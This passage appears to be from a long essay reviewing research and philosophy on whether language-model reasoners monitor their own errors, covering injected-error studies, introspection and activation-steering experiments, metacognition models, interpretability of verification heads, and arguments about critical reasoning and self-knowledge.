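|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song claimed a broader advantage in the first version of the paper but withdrew the claim in the current version, because the advantage came from one of three runs and Song had to exclude another run whose records could not be verified.

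Language may also have affected the result. Claude wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, and the scoring compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. Since Song had injected the errors, the same-session reviewer was not judging its own mistakes. The study offers some support for using a new session when a second review is needed, but little evidence on whether models review their own errors differently from errors they are shown.

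### Why a model cannot recognise its own steps by origin

All these experiments change the text around an error, by moving it to another turn or removing the conversation before it. This is necessary because a standard transformer cannot distinguish its own step from a planted one if the text is exactly the same.

Suppose a model has the same text in its context in two runs. In run A it samples "398" as the next token, and in run B an experimenter types "398". By Magarshak's lemma, the cache is then the same in both runs, so the next-token probabilities are too, as long as the texts match. If someone asks the model whether it wrote "398" and the probability of a yes is 0.8 in run A, it is also 0.8 in run B. The model's hit rate for planted steps therefore equals its false-alarm rate, so its $d'$ is zero. Training cannot change this, because a retrained model would also process the two runs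 identically.

In practice, however, an experimenter rarely types what the model would have written. Let $p$ be the probability that the model itself would have written a given token, and $q$ the probability that the experimenter would choose it. If half of all steps are planted, then:

$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{token}) = \frac{q}{q + p}$$

Suppose the experimenter always types "398", so $q$ is 1. If the model would have written "398" with a probability of 0.3, the chance that it was planted is 1/1.3, or 77%. The chance rises to 99.9% if the model's own probability was 0.001 and falls to 53% if it was 0.9. A model could therefore use the low probability it gave a step to infer that someone else probably wrote it.

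This inference fails in two situations that matter for error detection. The model's own step looks planted when the sampler draws an unlikely token, and a confident error looks like something the model would write. A signal based on improbability could therefore help a model catch errors caused by unlikely tokens, but not errors it was likely to make. The signal would also respond to unusual but correct steps.

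The argument allows for self-monitoring, but any advantage a model has with its own errors must come from how it processes the text.

### Surprise at unfamiliar text

Models carry information about how improbable a text was for them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and each other's answers. As each model read, the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no chat training, did not show the effect.

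G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal representation of surprise, which tracks how unlikely the model had predicted the latest token to be. A token's surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its predicted probability, so a probability of 0.3 gives a surprise of 1.2 and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. They found that this representation causally affects the entropy of what the model writes next.

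The model uses this information about its own processing, but in these experiments the information affected how certain the model was about its next word, not whether it corrected a mistake. Lower entropy on its own text could even make a model less likely to write "Wait" there. Unfamiliar text doesn't always make a model more critical, either. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ was less likely to recover from an altered solution when another model had written the opening.

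Some models can also identify text as not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text into the model's turn that argued for the option it normally rejects. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on their position, and never labelled its own text as foreign.

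Style mismatches mainly affected whether models labeled the text as foreign, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A model can therefore reverse a position inserted into its own turn without reporting the insertion. Both cues are differences between the text and what the model would normally write, as the identical-prefix argument requires.

### Making a model accept an inserted word

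Experimenters can get around the argument by changing the activations directly, so that the same text comes with a different internal state. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced such an experiment, and Lindsey (2026) describes it in detail in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its response instead of letting it answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually called the word an accident.

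Claude could have worked this out either by using the sentence and the question to recalculate what it would have said, or by reading its earlier activations, which already contained a prediction of its answer. To find out which, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

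Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. The first added a vector for an unrelated word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second added the "bread" vector after the inserted word, while Claude was reading the question about its intention. This did not produce a similar effect, so the timing mattered as well as the presence of the concept.

This experiment comes closer to showing self-monitoring than any of the injected-error experiments. The conversation text was the same with and without the vector, but using the vector to change an earlier internal state changed whether the model accepted a word as its own. Lindsey interprets that state as something like a prior intention.

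A less demanding explanation is that the vector may have changed how Claude understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural association with it. Claude would then have been judging whether the word fitted its distorted understanding of the sentence, which is still an evaluation of content. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence accurately with the vector present, so the vector probably had not simply overwritten the words. But a model could copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey also notes that models could draw on any representation between the raw input and a finished intention.

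The question about intention came from the user, so the experiment does not show that Claude would have checked on its own. "Bread" was also an odd word choice, not a reasoning mistake. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

Two studies from 2026 test related abilities, but neither repeats the experiment with inserted words. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used large open models to reproduce another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. A general sense that something is unusual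 would help a model decide to check its work but not identify what to correct.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) is closer to the "bread" experiment because it altered the cached activations from earlier in a conversation and removed the added vector before asking about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such information, the model detected 39.9% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Without a document, the injection barely affected its answers. Cached information can therefore affect what a model reports about itself, but here it did so only when the prompt had prepared the model to look for it, which a maths problem normally would not do.

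## Whether a monitor must be separate from what it monitors

When a reasoning model writes "17 × 24 = 398" and then corrects it, the same weights produce both the mistake and the correction. One could object that no part of the model monitors another, and that the network just keeps predicting the next token. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how separate a monitor has to be.

### Object level and meta-level

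Psychologists usually describe monitoring in terms of two levels. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognitive processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps an up-to-date model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop what the object level is doing.

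When a student learns vocabulary, for example, her object level stores and retrieves the words. Her meta-level holds an estimate of how well she knows each word and a target for how well she needs to know it. Each attempt to recall a word updates the estimate, and she keeps studying the word until the estimate reaches the target.

People can badly misjudge how well they have learned something. In one experiment, students had to study each item until they were sure they would remember it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens still count such judgments as monitoring, because even inaccurate information about oneself can guide what one does next.

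They also describe arrangements that lack a proper meta-level. A controller that gets no feedback isn't monitoring. A spy, or a time traveller who isn't allowed to change history, has information but no control. Two department heads who brief each other on their departments exchange information equally, so neither is the meta-level of the other.

These definitions describe the direction in which information flows, but not what "separate" means. A monitor could be a different mechanism, as when an editor checks a reporter's article. It could be a different representation, as when the reporter notes that she wrote the fourth paragraph from memory, since the note is about her work and is not part of the article. Or it could be the same mechanism at a later time and in another role, as when she has no note and rereads the article the next morning.

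### Three models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) shows mathematically how separation affects error detection. In the basic case, a person judges whether something on a screen is moving left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). Her brain produces a noisy sample of evidence, $X_{act}$, and she answers "right" if it is above zero. Her confidence is the probability that her answer is correct, and it depends on a sample $X_{conf}$. Fleming and Daw compare three models, which differ in where $X_{conf}$ comes from.

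In the first-order model, the two samples are identical. In the post-decisional model, $X_{conf}$ is the original sample plus new evidence that arrives after the decision. In the second-order model, $X_{conf}$ is a distinct sample, whose correlation with $X_{act}$ is $\rho$. The person has no direct access to $X_{act}$, so she infers what it probably was from $X_{conf}$ and from her own answer, $a$:

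$$P(d \mid X_{conf}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{conf}) \int P(a \mid X_{act})\, P(X_{act} \mid X_{conf}, d)\, dX_{act}$$

The first factor is the probability of each direction given the confidence sample. The integral is the probability that she would have given her answer if that direction were correct, averaged over the decision samples she might have had.

Suppose the motion is to the right, but her decision sample is −0.2, so she answers "left". Her confidence sample is +1.0. Both samples have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.6. The confidence sample alone gives a probability of 0.881 for rightward motion and 0.119 for leftward motion. Given that sample, the probability that she answers "left" is 0.106 if the motion is to the right and 0.401 if it is to the left. Multiplying the two probabilities for each direction gives 0.093 for right and 0.048 for left, so the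 probability that "left" is correct is 0.048/0.141, or 34%.

| Model | Evidence behind her confidence | Confidence in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | −0.2 | 60% |
| Post-decisional, before new evidence | −0.2 | 60% |
| Post-decisional, after a new sample of +1.0 | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | 17% |
| Second-order | A separate sample of +1.0 and her answer | 34% |

Confidence below 50% amounts to detecting an error. The first-order model can never produce it, because any sample that favoured "right" would have made her answer "right". The post-decisional model can, but only after new evidence arrives. The second-order model can detect the error at once, using evidence her brain already had when she answered.

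That evidence still has to include information the decision didn't use. With the settings above, the second-order model detects about 57% of its errors if the two samples are independent, 30% if $\rho$ is 0.6, 13% if $\rho$ is 0.9, and none if $\rho$ is 1. A system cannot detect its own errors if its confidence depends on exactly the same state as its answer.

Fleming and Daw leave open how the brain gets two samples. They might come from parallel pathways, or the confidence sample might be a later or noisier state of the same neural activity. The model therefore requires a different representation for confidence, but a single mechanism could produce both samples.

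Some human evidence supports the second-order model. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, participants' confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when given after answering than before. Only this model predicts the result, because in it a person's answer gives her information about a decision sample she can't inspect.

Fleming and Daw describe this calculation as equivalent to judging another person's performance. That blurs the contrast between self-monitoring and evaluating content, since a person could monitor herself with the method she uses on others. It would still be self-monitoring because she applies the method to a hidden state of her own, using an estimate of how reliable her own decisions are.

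### AI systems built with a meta-level

Programmers have built systems in which the monitor is plainly separate from what it monitors. A short history by IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, begins with TEIRESIAS, a program from the 1970s that extended the medical expert system MYCIN. TEIRESIAS used meta-rules to evaluate and revise its ordinary rules. A later design, MIDCA, has one cycle that solves problems and another that monitors the first, detects failures and changes strategy.

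Russell and Wefald (1991) treated how much to think as a decision in its own right. In their framework, known as metareasoning, an inner loop works on the problem, and an outer loop chooses what the inner loop computes next and when it stops.

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each check deducts 1 point. The inner loop's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the outer loop estimates that a check would raise this to 95%. The expected gain is 1.5 points, which is more than the deduction, so the check is worth doing. If a further check would raise the chance only to 97%, it would gain 0.2 points, and the outer loop should stop. To make this choice, the outer loop needs an estimate of how well the inner loop's checks work, but it doesn't need the answer. That estimate is a simple version of the model that Nelson and Narens place in the meta-level.

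Truth maintenance systems also keep their record of reasons in a separate component. Separate components are easier to design and inspect, so engineers had good reason to choose them. These programs show that a monitor can be built as a separate meta-level, but they don't establish that it has to be.

### Arguments for separation

One argument for separation is that if a single state is both the answer and the evaluation of the answer, the evaluation can never disagree with the answer. The first-order model has this problem. The argument is convincing, but it requires only that the evaluation have its own representation. The same system can produce both the answer and the evaluation, just as the reporter wrote both her fourth paragraph and the note about it.

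Another argument concerns shared faults. If a solver gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong, and a check catches a share $c$ of those errors, the share of wrong answers left is:

$$e(1 - c)$$

This assumes that every error the check catches gets repaired, and that the check never makes a right answer wrong. If $e$ is 20%, a check that catches 90% of errors leaves 2% of answers wrong, and one that catches 30% leaves 14% wrong.

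The same check could catch 90% of other people's errors but only 30% of the solver's own. Suppose two-thirds of the solver's errors come from a fault that the check shares, such as a wrongly memorised product. The check misses all of these and catches 90% of the remaining third, which is 30% of the total.

Repeating the check doesn't fix this. If every miss were random, a second check would cut the wrong answers from 2% to 0.2%. With the shared fault, it would cut them only from 14% to 13.4%.

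Phan and colleagues found that R1 models recovered from injected errors far more often than from their own. This result fits this pattern, although the models' own errors also tended to be on harder problems.

A monitor is less useful if it shares faults with what it monitors, but it can still be a monitor. Someone who checks her arithmetic twice using a wrongly memorised product is still monitoring her work. A separate mechanism doesn't guarantee separate faults either, since two models trained on the same text could have learned the same falsehood.

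A single system can avoid its own fault by solving the problem a different way. A model that has memorised 17 × 24 wrongly may still get the right answer by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. Some errors also come from sampling rather than from the weights, and these may not recur on a second attempt.

### Arguments against separation

The simplest argument against requiring a separate monitor is that one process can regulate itself. OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, presents Nelson and Narens's principles alongside the older idea of TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit"). A carpenter looks at a nail, hits it if it sticks out, looks again, and stops when it is flush. A single loop controls both the hammering and when it stops, without any model of the carpenter's thinking.

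But the carpenter tests only the nail. TOTE therefore shows that a system can correct its work without a meta-level, as reasoning models do on the content reading, though not that it can monitor its own processing without one.

Feelings are a better example. OECS describes how people learn to rely on signs that have accompanied success, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. The process that produces the answer also produces the feeling of ease, and a person can use that feeling without a theory of her own memory. Such feelings can mislead because an answer can come easily for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

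A system may also be able to detect its errors without a separate monitor, by re-evaluating its decisions later. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two ways people's confidence can diverge from their decisions. They may draw on different information for each, or they may keep accumulating evidence after deciding, which requires only more time.

The arguments for separation therefore show that a monitor needs a representation that can conflict with the work, but not that it needs its own mechanism. The mechanism that produced the work can form such a representation by processing the work again in a different state.

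### The same weights in two roles

In a reasoning model, producing an answer and checking it are clearly separate in time and role. The model predicts a number at the equals sign, and a few tokens later it can evaluate that number. It is an empirical question whether the model also has a distinct representation of how reliable its answer is and a distinct mechanism for checking it.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies Fleming and Daw's distinction to the confidence a language model states. On a first-order account, the model bases its confidence on the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. On a second-order account, it bases its confidence on a further evaluation, such as how well the answer fits the question.

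A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), argues that token probabilities alone can't be used to detect an error, because the chosen answer always has the highest probability. This holds only if the model always picks the most probable token. When a sampler draws 398 although 408 had a higher probability, the probabilities are evidence against the answer.

The same paper reports earlier evidence for a distinct representation. At the line break after an answer, models cache a confidence signal that influences the confidence they state and differs from the token probabilities. This signal is a good candidate for the confidence sample in the second-order model, though the same weights that produce the answer also produce the signal, one position later. But if the signal evaluates how well the answer fits the question, it assesses content rather than the process that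 produced the answer, even though it is represented separately from the answer.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On questions unlike the training data, the models' confidence tracked the consistency of their answers more closely than it tracked correctness. The paper calls this "first-person metacognition" because the model reads out how concentrated its beliefs are. This readout is about the model's own state, but it is close to the first-order model of confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be highly confident in it.

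The clearest evidence of a separate mechanism comes from arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small language models judge whether worked solutions to one-step addition problems were valid, then traced which parts of each network affected the judgement.

Consistency heads did much of the error detection. These are attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and they compare the result of the sum with the final answer. The models could therefore reject "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", where the two numbers differ, but they often accepted the error when both numbers were 16. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of prompt pairs correctly when one of the numbers was wrong, but only 12% when both were.

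Yet all four models could do the addition perfectly. They computed the sum mainly in the higher layers but ran the check in the middle layers, before the result was available. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 into layer 1 at the next digit, Qwen's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by "around 81%", apparently in percentage points.

Separation was therefore the problem in these models. The check was independent of the calculation but had no access to the calculation's result, so what Nelson and Narens describe as the upward flow of information from the object level was missing. A good monitor needs that information, but must be separate enough that its assessment can differ from the object level's output.

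This result also suggests why writing out a check helps a model. In a standard transformer, information from a high layer cannot reach lower layers at later positions unless the model first writes it as a token. Writing "340 + 68 = 408" makes a result from the higher layers available to every layer, much as the researchers' copying did. The experiment used small non-reasoning models, sums of two single digits and injected errors, so it is unknown whether this explains the behaviour of large reasoning models.

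Reasoning models also show signs of separate checking components. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads can stop a model from verifying its answers, and that a DeepSeek-R1 model has similar components. The paper does not claim to have found the whole mechanism. In the task it studied, the model could verify an answer against information in the context, so these heads may only compare pieces of text.

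### What would count as a meta-level in a transformer

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states, such as that it produced its answer by guessing. Being able to read a state from the activations is not enough to meet these conditions.

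They explain the second condition using reflective computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations were unusually large might be very accurate, but on this view it would not be monitoring anything as such.

This standard is so demanding that the conflict detector Yeung and colleagues proposed for human errors would fail it too, since that detector is also little more than a threshold on activity. Singh and colleagues limit their claim to the strong sense of introspection, and a system could fail their test while still monitoring itself in the minimal way that a SAT solver does.

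The self-monitoring reading requires a state that tracks the model's processing and affects its revisions. To count as a meta-level, that state must also represent something about the processing, for example that the calculation behind "398" was unreliable.

Behaviour alone can't establish that a model's monitor is separate from what it monitors. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models answer questions and then keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, so information about errors affected its decisions. But it could have done this without a separate monitor, by solving each problem again and comparing the results.

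Five other models kept almost all their answers. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, though a model with no monitoring would behave the same way. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, and nearly all of those it withdrew were correct.

Models' stated confidence also gives little sign that they represent their own particular abilities. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared the confidence judgements of 20 models on six benchmarks. Once he removed the items on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. On factual questions, the models tended to be less confident on the same items, but differed in how readily they claimed to know the answer. A meta-level that modelled its own object level should predict its performance better, although a model might have such information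 and not express it.

Interpretability research has found several of the parts a monitor would need. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes estimate confidence more accurately from activations recorded after the model writes a solution than from those recorded before, and that the middle layers usually give the best estimates. So information about reliability builds up as the model answers, whether or not the model uses it.

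Some probe results may not reflect the model's processing. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe for "computational effort" was perfectly accurate at the first layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. The model had barely begun to process the prompt at that layer, so the probe was probably detecting the prompt's wording.

The critique vector affects behaviour, as control requires, but nobody has shown that it carries information about how a calculation went. Singh and colleagues tested whether four open models could detect tampering with their activations. The models often reported tampering when the prompt alone had pushed them towards a concept. They seemed to detect something unusual without representing what had happened to their internal states.

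None of these studies shows a single state with all the required properties. Bertolazzi and colleagues mapped both calculation and checking in the same models, but found that the checking largely ran without the result of the calculation.

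## Whether checking one's reasoning requires thinking about one's own mind

Someone who checks the calculation "17 × 24 = 398" might come up with any of these sentences:

- "398 is wrong."
- "That step does not follow."
- "I believed it on poor grounds."

"398 is wrong" is about a number, and "that step does not follow" is about how one line relates to the lines before it. Both can be true no matter who wrote the lines, even if nobody believed them. Only "I believed it on poor grounds" is about the speaker's mind, since it attributes a belief to her and criticises how she came to hold it.

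These faults can occur separately. In "408 is even, so it is divisible by 4", the conclusion is true but does not follow, since 406 is also even and is not divisible by 4. Someone who guesses that 17 × 24 is 408 has written nothing false or invalid, but has poor grounds for believing the answer.

Content-level judgements are about the problem and the written steps, while state-level judgements ascribe a state to the reasoner. On the content reading, a model's revisions involve only content-level judgements. Some philosophers have argued that critical reasoning requires state-level judgements. If they are right, a model that only evaluates content can correct its answers but does not reason critically.

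### The argument that critical reasoners must know their own beliefs

Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1988 that people cannot rationally adjust their beliefs without knowing what they believe. Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, quotes four versions of his argument and rejects them all. The most detailed version concerns a conflict between beliefs. Suppose Lena believes that the library is open, and that if it is open, its lights are on. She then sees that its windows are dark. Applied to her, the argument goes like this:

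1. The library is open, an open library has its lights on, and the lights are off. These cannot all be true.
2. The conflict is a problem for Lena only if she believes all three propositions. Three conflicting sentences in a novel would not trouble her.
3. So she can see that she has a problem only if she knows that she believes them, or at least that she is disposed to or has some reason to.
4. She cannot resolve the problem rationally unless she sees it.
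5. So she needs to know something about her own beliefs.

Fricke objects that step 3 does not follow from step 2. A figure is a circle only if all its points are equally far from a centre, but a child can recognise a circle without knowing that. Lena only has to notice that there are good reasons to accept each proposition and that the propositions cannot all be true. These thoughts are about the library and the evidence, and they are enough to make her look further.

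Shoemaker also argued that someone who noticed such a conflict but had no idea what she believed would have to think "that the facts were inconsistent". Fricke replies that people usually just lose the old belief. Someone who expects to find a key in a drawer but finds the drawer empty stops believing that the key is there. She may then infer that she was wrong, but she doesn't need that inference to change her mind.

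Shoemaker accepted that some revision is automatic. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the reply in a 2009 version of the argument is that people also do things such as running experiments to resolve an inconsistency, and only beliefs about their beliefs could make sense of that behaviour. Fricke agrees that scientists keep track of what they know and what they merely suspect. But they do so in notes and publications, which other people can also read, so they don't need special access to their own minds. A model's trace can similarly contain a line such as "I have only checked this for even numbers" that any later reader could use.

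Tyler Burge's argument, in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), is about a more demanding activity. He defines critical reasoning as "reasoning guided by an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such", a definition that *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* quotes. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Critical reasoners assess their reasons as reasons.
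2. To do this, they make judgements about their own thoughts and reasons.
3. This review makes their reasoning more rational.
4. It could not do so if they had no right to rely on those judgements.
5. So they have that right, which Burge calls an entitlement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains that the entitlement comes from the role these judgements play in critical thinking, not from a convention of trusting people's self-reports.

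Burge also holds that review must bear directly on what the reasoner reviews, and Sorgiovanni defends this claim in *The Agential Point of View*. If Lena concludes that her own belief has no support, she thereby has a reason to give it up, whereas if she concludes the same about her brother's belief, she still has to persuade him. On this view, a critical reasoner needs to treat the belief under review as her own, and judgements about sentences alone don't seem to let her do that.

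Even if Burge is right, much knowledge of one's own thoughts is useless for finding mistakes. The thought "I am thinking that 17 × 24 is 398" is true whenever someone has it, because having it includes thinking that 17 × 24 is 398, even though the correct answer is 408. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* sets out the objection that such self-verifying judgements do not help a reasoner avoid simple logical errors. To help, a judgement about one's own belief would have to be about how the belief arose or how well the reasoner's grounds support it.

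### Checking reasons without mentioning a belief

The second step of Burge's argument is the weakest, because people can assess reasons without thinking about their own thoughts. Christopher Peacocke made this objection in 1996. He distinguished first-tier thought, which is about the world, from second-tier thought, which is about relations between contents, such as whether one proposition supports another or follows from it. Lena might realise that dark windows are poor evidence that the library is closed, because its reading rooms face a courtyard. She has then assessed a reason as a reason, which is what Burge requires of a critical reasoner, without ascribing a belief to herself or anyone else.

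"That step does not follow" is second-tier thought, as is most of what mathematicians do when they check a proof, including their own. Burge could reply that countless propositions support or contradict one another, and that a reasoner has to know which ones she has accepted before their relations can guide her. But the way she uses a proposition can show that she accepts it. Suppose Lena was going to return a book and now stops relying on the library being closed. Her assessment has guided her, although she never thought about what she had accepted. Peacocke's view therefore seems right about checking arguments, and the ability to check them is not evidence of state-level thought.

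Gareth Evans observed that people usually settle whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, not by examining themselves, as Bermúdez (2026) puts it in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*. Someone who wonders whether she believes that the cathedral dates from the fifteenth century thinks about the cathedral. This further weakens the link between state-level sentences and self-monitoring. Alex Byrne turned Evans's observation into a rule, which Fricke defends as promising: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

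A model could report what it thinks about a question by considering only the question's subject. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of being asked whether you would say yes or no if someone asked you whether Lincoln was the 14th president. You only need to think about Lincoln to answer. Similarly, a model could write "I now think the answer is 408" just by working out 17 × 24, so the sentence would be evidence that it can multiply.

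But Evans's method only reveals what someone believes now, which limits its use for error correction. A person who reconsiders 17 × 24 will conclude that she believes it is 408, but that doesn't tell her whether she believed 398 a minute ago, let alone why. So to judge that she believed something on poor grounds, she needs a memory, a record or an inference from what she did. Fricke mentions a related objection by Brie Gertler, that considering the question may create a belief instead of revealing an existing one.

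Hilary Kornblith doubts that judgements about one's own reasoning have any special authority. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that reflection does not escape the weaknesses of ordinary thinking. If people can form beliefs about the world unreliably, they can also form beliefs about their beliefs unreliably, and checking those would start a regress. People who reflect on why they believe something often just find reasons to go on believing it. Whether reflection improves reasoning is therefore an empirical question. The same is true of a model, whose judgement that it had poor grounds would come from the same weights as the mistake.

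### Thinking about sentences

José Luis Bermúdez defends a different requirement, which seems to suit a system that reads its own text. He holds that people can think about thoughts only by thinking about sentences that express them. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007), he sums this up as "Intentional ascent requires semantic ascent", where intentional ascent is thinking about thoughts and semantic ascent is thinking about words. To judge whether one thought follows from another, a person has to hold both in mind in a form that shows their structure. The sentence "the church is to the left of the restaurant" separates the church, the restaurant and the relation between them, which a mental picture of the scene doesn't do.

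People mostly do this in inner speech, but Bermúdez also allows for sentences written down or spoken aloud, even by someone else. A trace therefore provides what his account requires, because each step is a sentence with visible structure, and the model can compare it with the other steps.

Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, argue that people can reflect without inner speech, which is usually thought to develop at six or seven. They cite a study by Gardier and Geurten in which children aged two and a half to four and a half answered memory questions, then pointed to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character to show how sure they were. The children could also ask for a cue when they thought they had answered wrongly. In a 1981 experiment by Evans and Brooks, adults judged whether arguments were valid while repeating a counting sequence aloud, which interferes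 with inner speech, and did no worse than a control group.

The experiment on arguments is weaker evidence against Bermúdez than it seems. If the participants could see the arguments in writing, they had sentences to think about and did not need inner speech. The children's confidence judgements are harder for him to explain, because the children were judging their own answers, not a relation between sentences. Bermúdez replies to such findings in general terms, proposing that creatures without language have simpler abilities that resemble thinking about thoughts. These abilities may include a simple sense of being unsure.

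Bermúdez's account also supports self-monitoring in models less than it first appears to. He treats thoughts and propositions as equivalent when he discusses the evaluation of reasoning, so "thinking about thoughts" can mean thinking about a proposition without thinking about anyone's mind. A proofreader who finds a contradiction in a stranger's article does this. He also claims only that thinking about thoughts requires thinking about sentences, and a system could think about sentences without thinking about thoughts. Finally, his claim is about conscious thinking, and it is unknown whether models think consciously.

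### Suppositions and recurrent weaknesses

Even if checking an argument doesn't require state-level thought, other tasks might, such as telling a supposition from a belief. The standard proof that √2 is irrational starts by supposing that it is rational and then derives a contradiction. A checker who took every line as a claim would report an error where there is none. According to Burge, a critical reasoner can distinguish what they assert from what they merely consider.

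However, the word "suppose" is enough to show a checker that a line is a supposition. A SAT solver similarly labels some assignments as guesses. The label describes the line's role in the argument, and a stranger could use it as well as the writer. A checker needs to know the writer's attitude only when the writer has left a supposition unmarked, and even then the checker can often infer it from how the argument continues.

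A reasoner can catch the errors caused by a recurrent weakness without knowing that it has the weakness. A student who realises "I tend to drop minus signs" can check her signs and save time on everything else. But she would catch the same errors if a teacher told her to check the signs in every expansion, even if she didn't know why. A model can also read about its earlier slips in a long trace. If it has already corrected two signs, "check the remaining signs" is a sensible conclusion about the text.

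A model usually has no record of the mistakes it made on earlier problems. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model that trains on each problem separately and has no persistent memory would not benefit from learning general patterns about its own reasoning. This overlooks that training on every problem changes the same weights. If a model's attempts keep failing because it drops signs, reinforcement learning can make it more likely to check signs. The model would then compensate for its own weakness without needing to judge that it has one.

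### A total that passes every check

Discounting a conclusion because of how one reached it is the task most likely to require thinking about one's own mental states. Suppose Mara, the treasurer of a sports club, adds up a column of expenses twice and gets £4,318 both times. The correct total is £4,381.

Mara works some nights as a nurse. When she is rested, 2% of her totals are wrong, and adding the column again reveals 90% of those errors. After a night shift, 20% of her totals are wrong, and adding again reveals only 30% of the errors, because she tends to repeat the same slip. If she never changes a right total, the probability that a total is wrong although both additions agree is:

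$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)}$$

Here $e$ is the share of totals that are wrong at first, and $c$ is the share of those errors that Mara finds by adding again. When she is rested, the probability is 0.002/0.982, or about 0.2%. After a night shift it is 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. The columns and totals could be identical on both days.

Content-level checking has failed here, since Mara went over the addition and missed the error. But if she thinks "I did this after a night shift, and I make mistakes when I'm tired", she has a reason to give the sheet to someone else, who may find the error.

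A content-level paraphrase can partly justify discounting the total. Someone could reason that a fifth of the totals the club's treasurer adds after a night shift are wrong, and that she added this one after a night shift. The paraphrase contains no "I" and mentions no belief, and a colleague with access to Mara's work rota could use it. So discounting a conclusion requires information about how someone reached it, but not necessarily thoughts about her mind. The sheet doesn't contain that information, so rechecking the figures couldn't supply it.

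The paraphrase fails when Mara decides what to do next. Suppose she finds the sheet, marked "added after a night shift", and doesn't realise that she wrote it that morning. She would distrust the total, add the column again, and trust the new total. She would distrust her recheck only if she realised that she was the tired person. John Perry argued in 1979 that such first-person thoughts cannot be replaced by descriptions, because a description guides someone's action only if she knows that it applies to her.

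The same result is possible without first-person thought. The club could use software that reads the rota and sends the sheet to a colleague whenever Mara, the treasurer, has worked the night before, so she would never have to think about her tiredness. A system's state can control what happens next because of how the system works, even if nothing represents that state as belonging to the system.

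People may have a way of checking their reasoning that falls between re-evaluating its content and thinking about their own minds. Shea proposes that steps in a person's reasoning can come with "a feeling of reliability", which can help her decide what to accept. This feeling depends on how a step went, so it carries information that the written step lacks. But a person can have it without having a concept of belief or thinking about herself. If Mara's additions felt less reliable after a night shift, she could distrust them without checking her rota.

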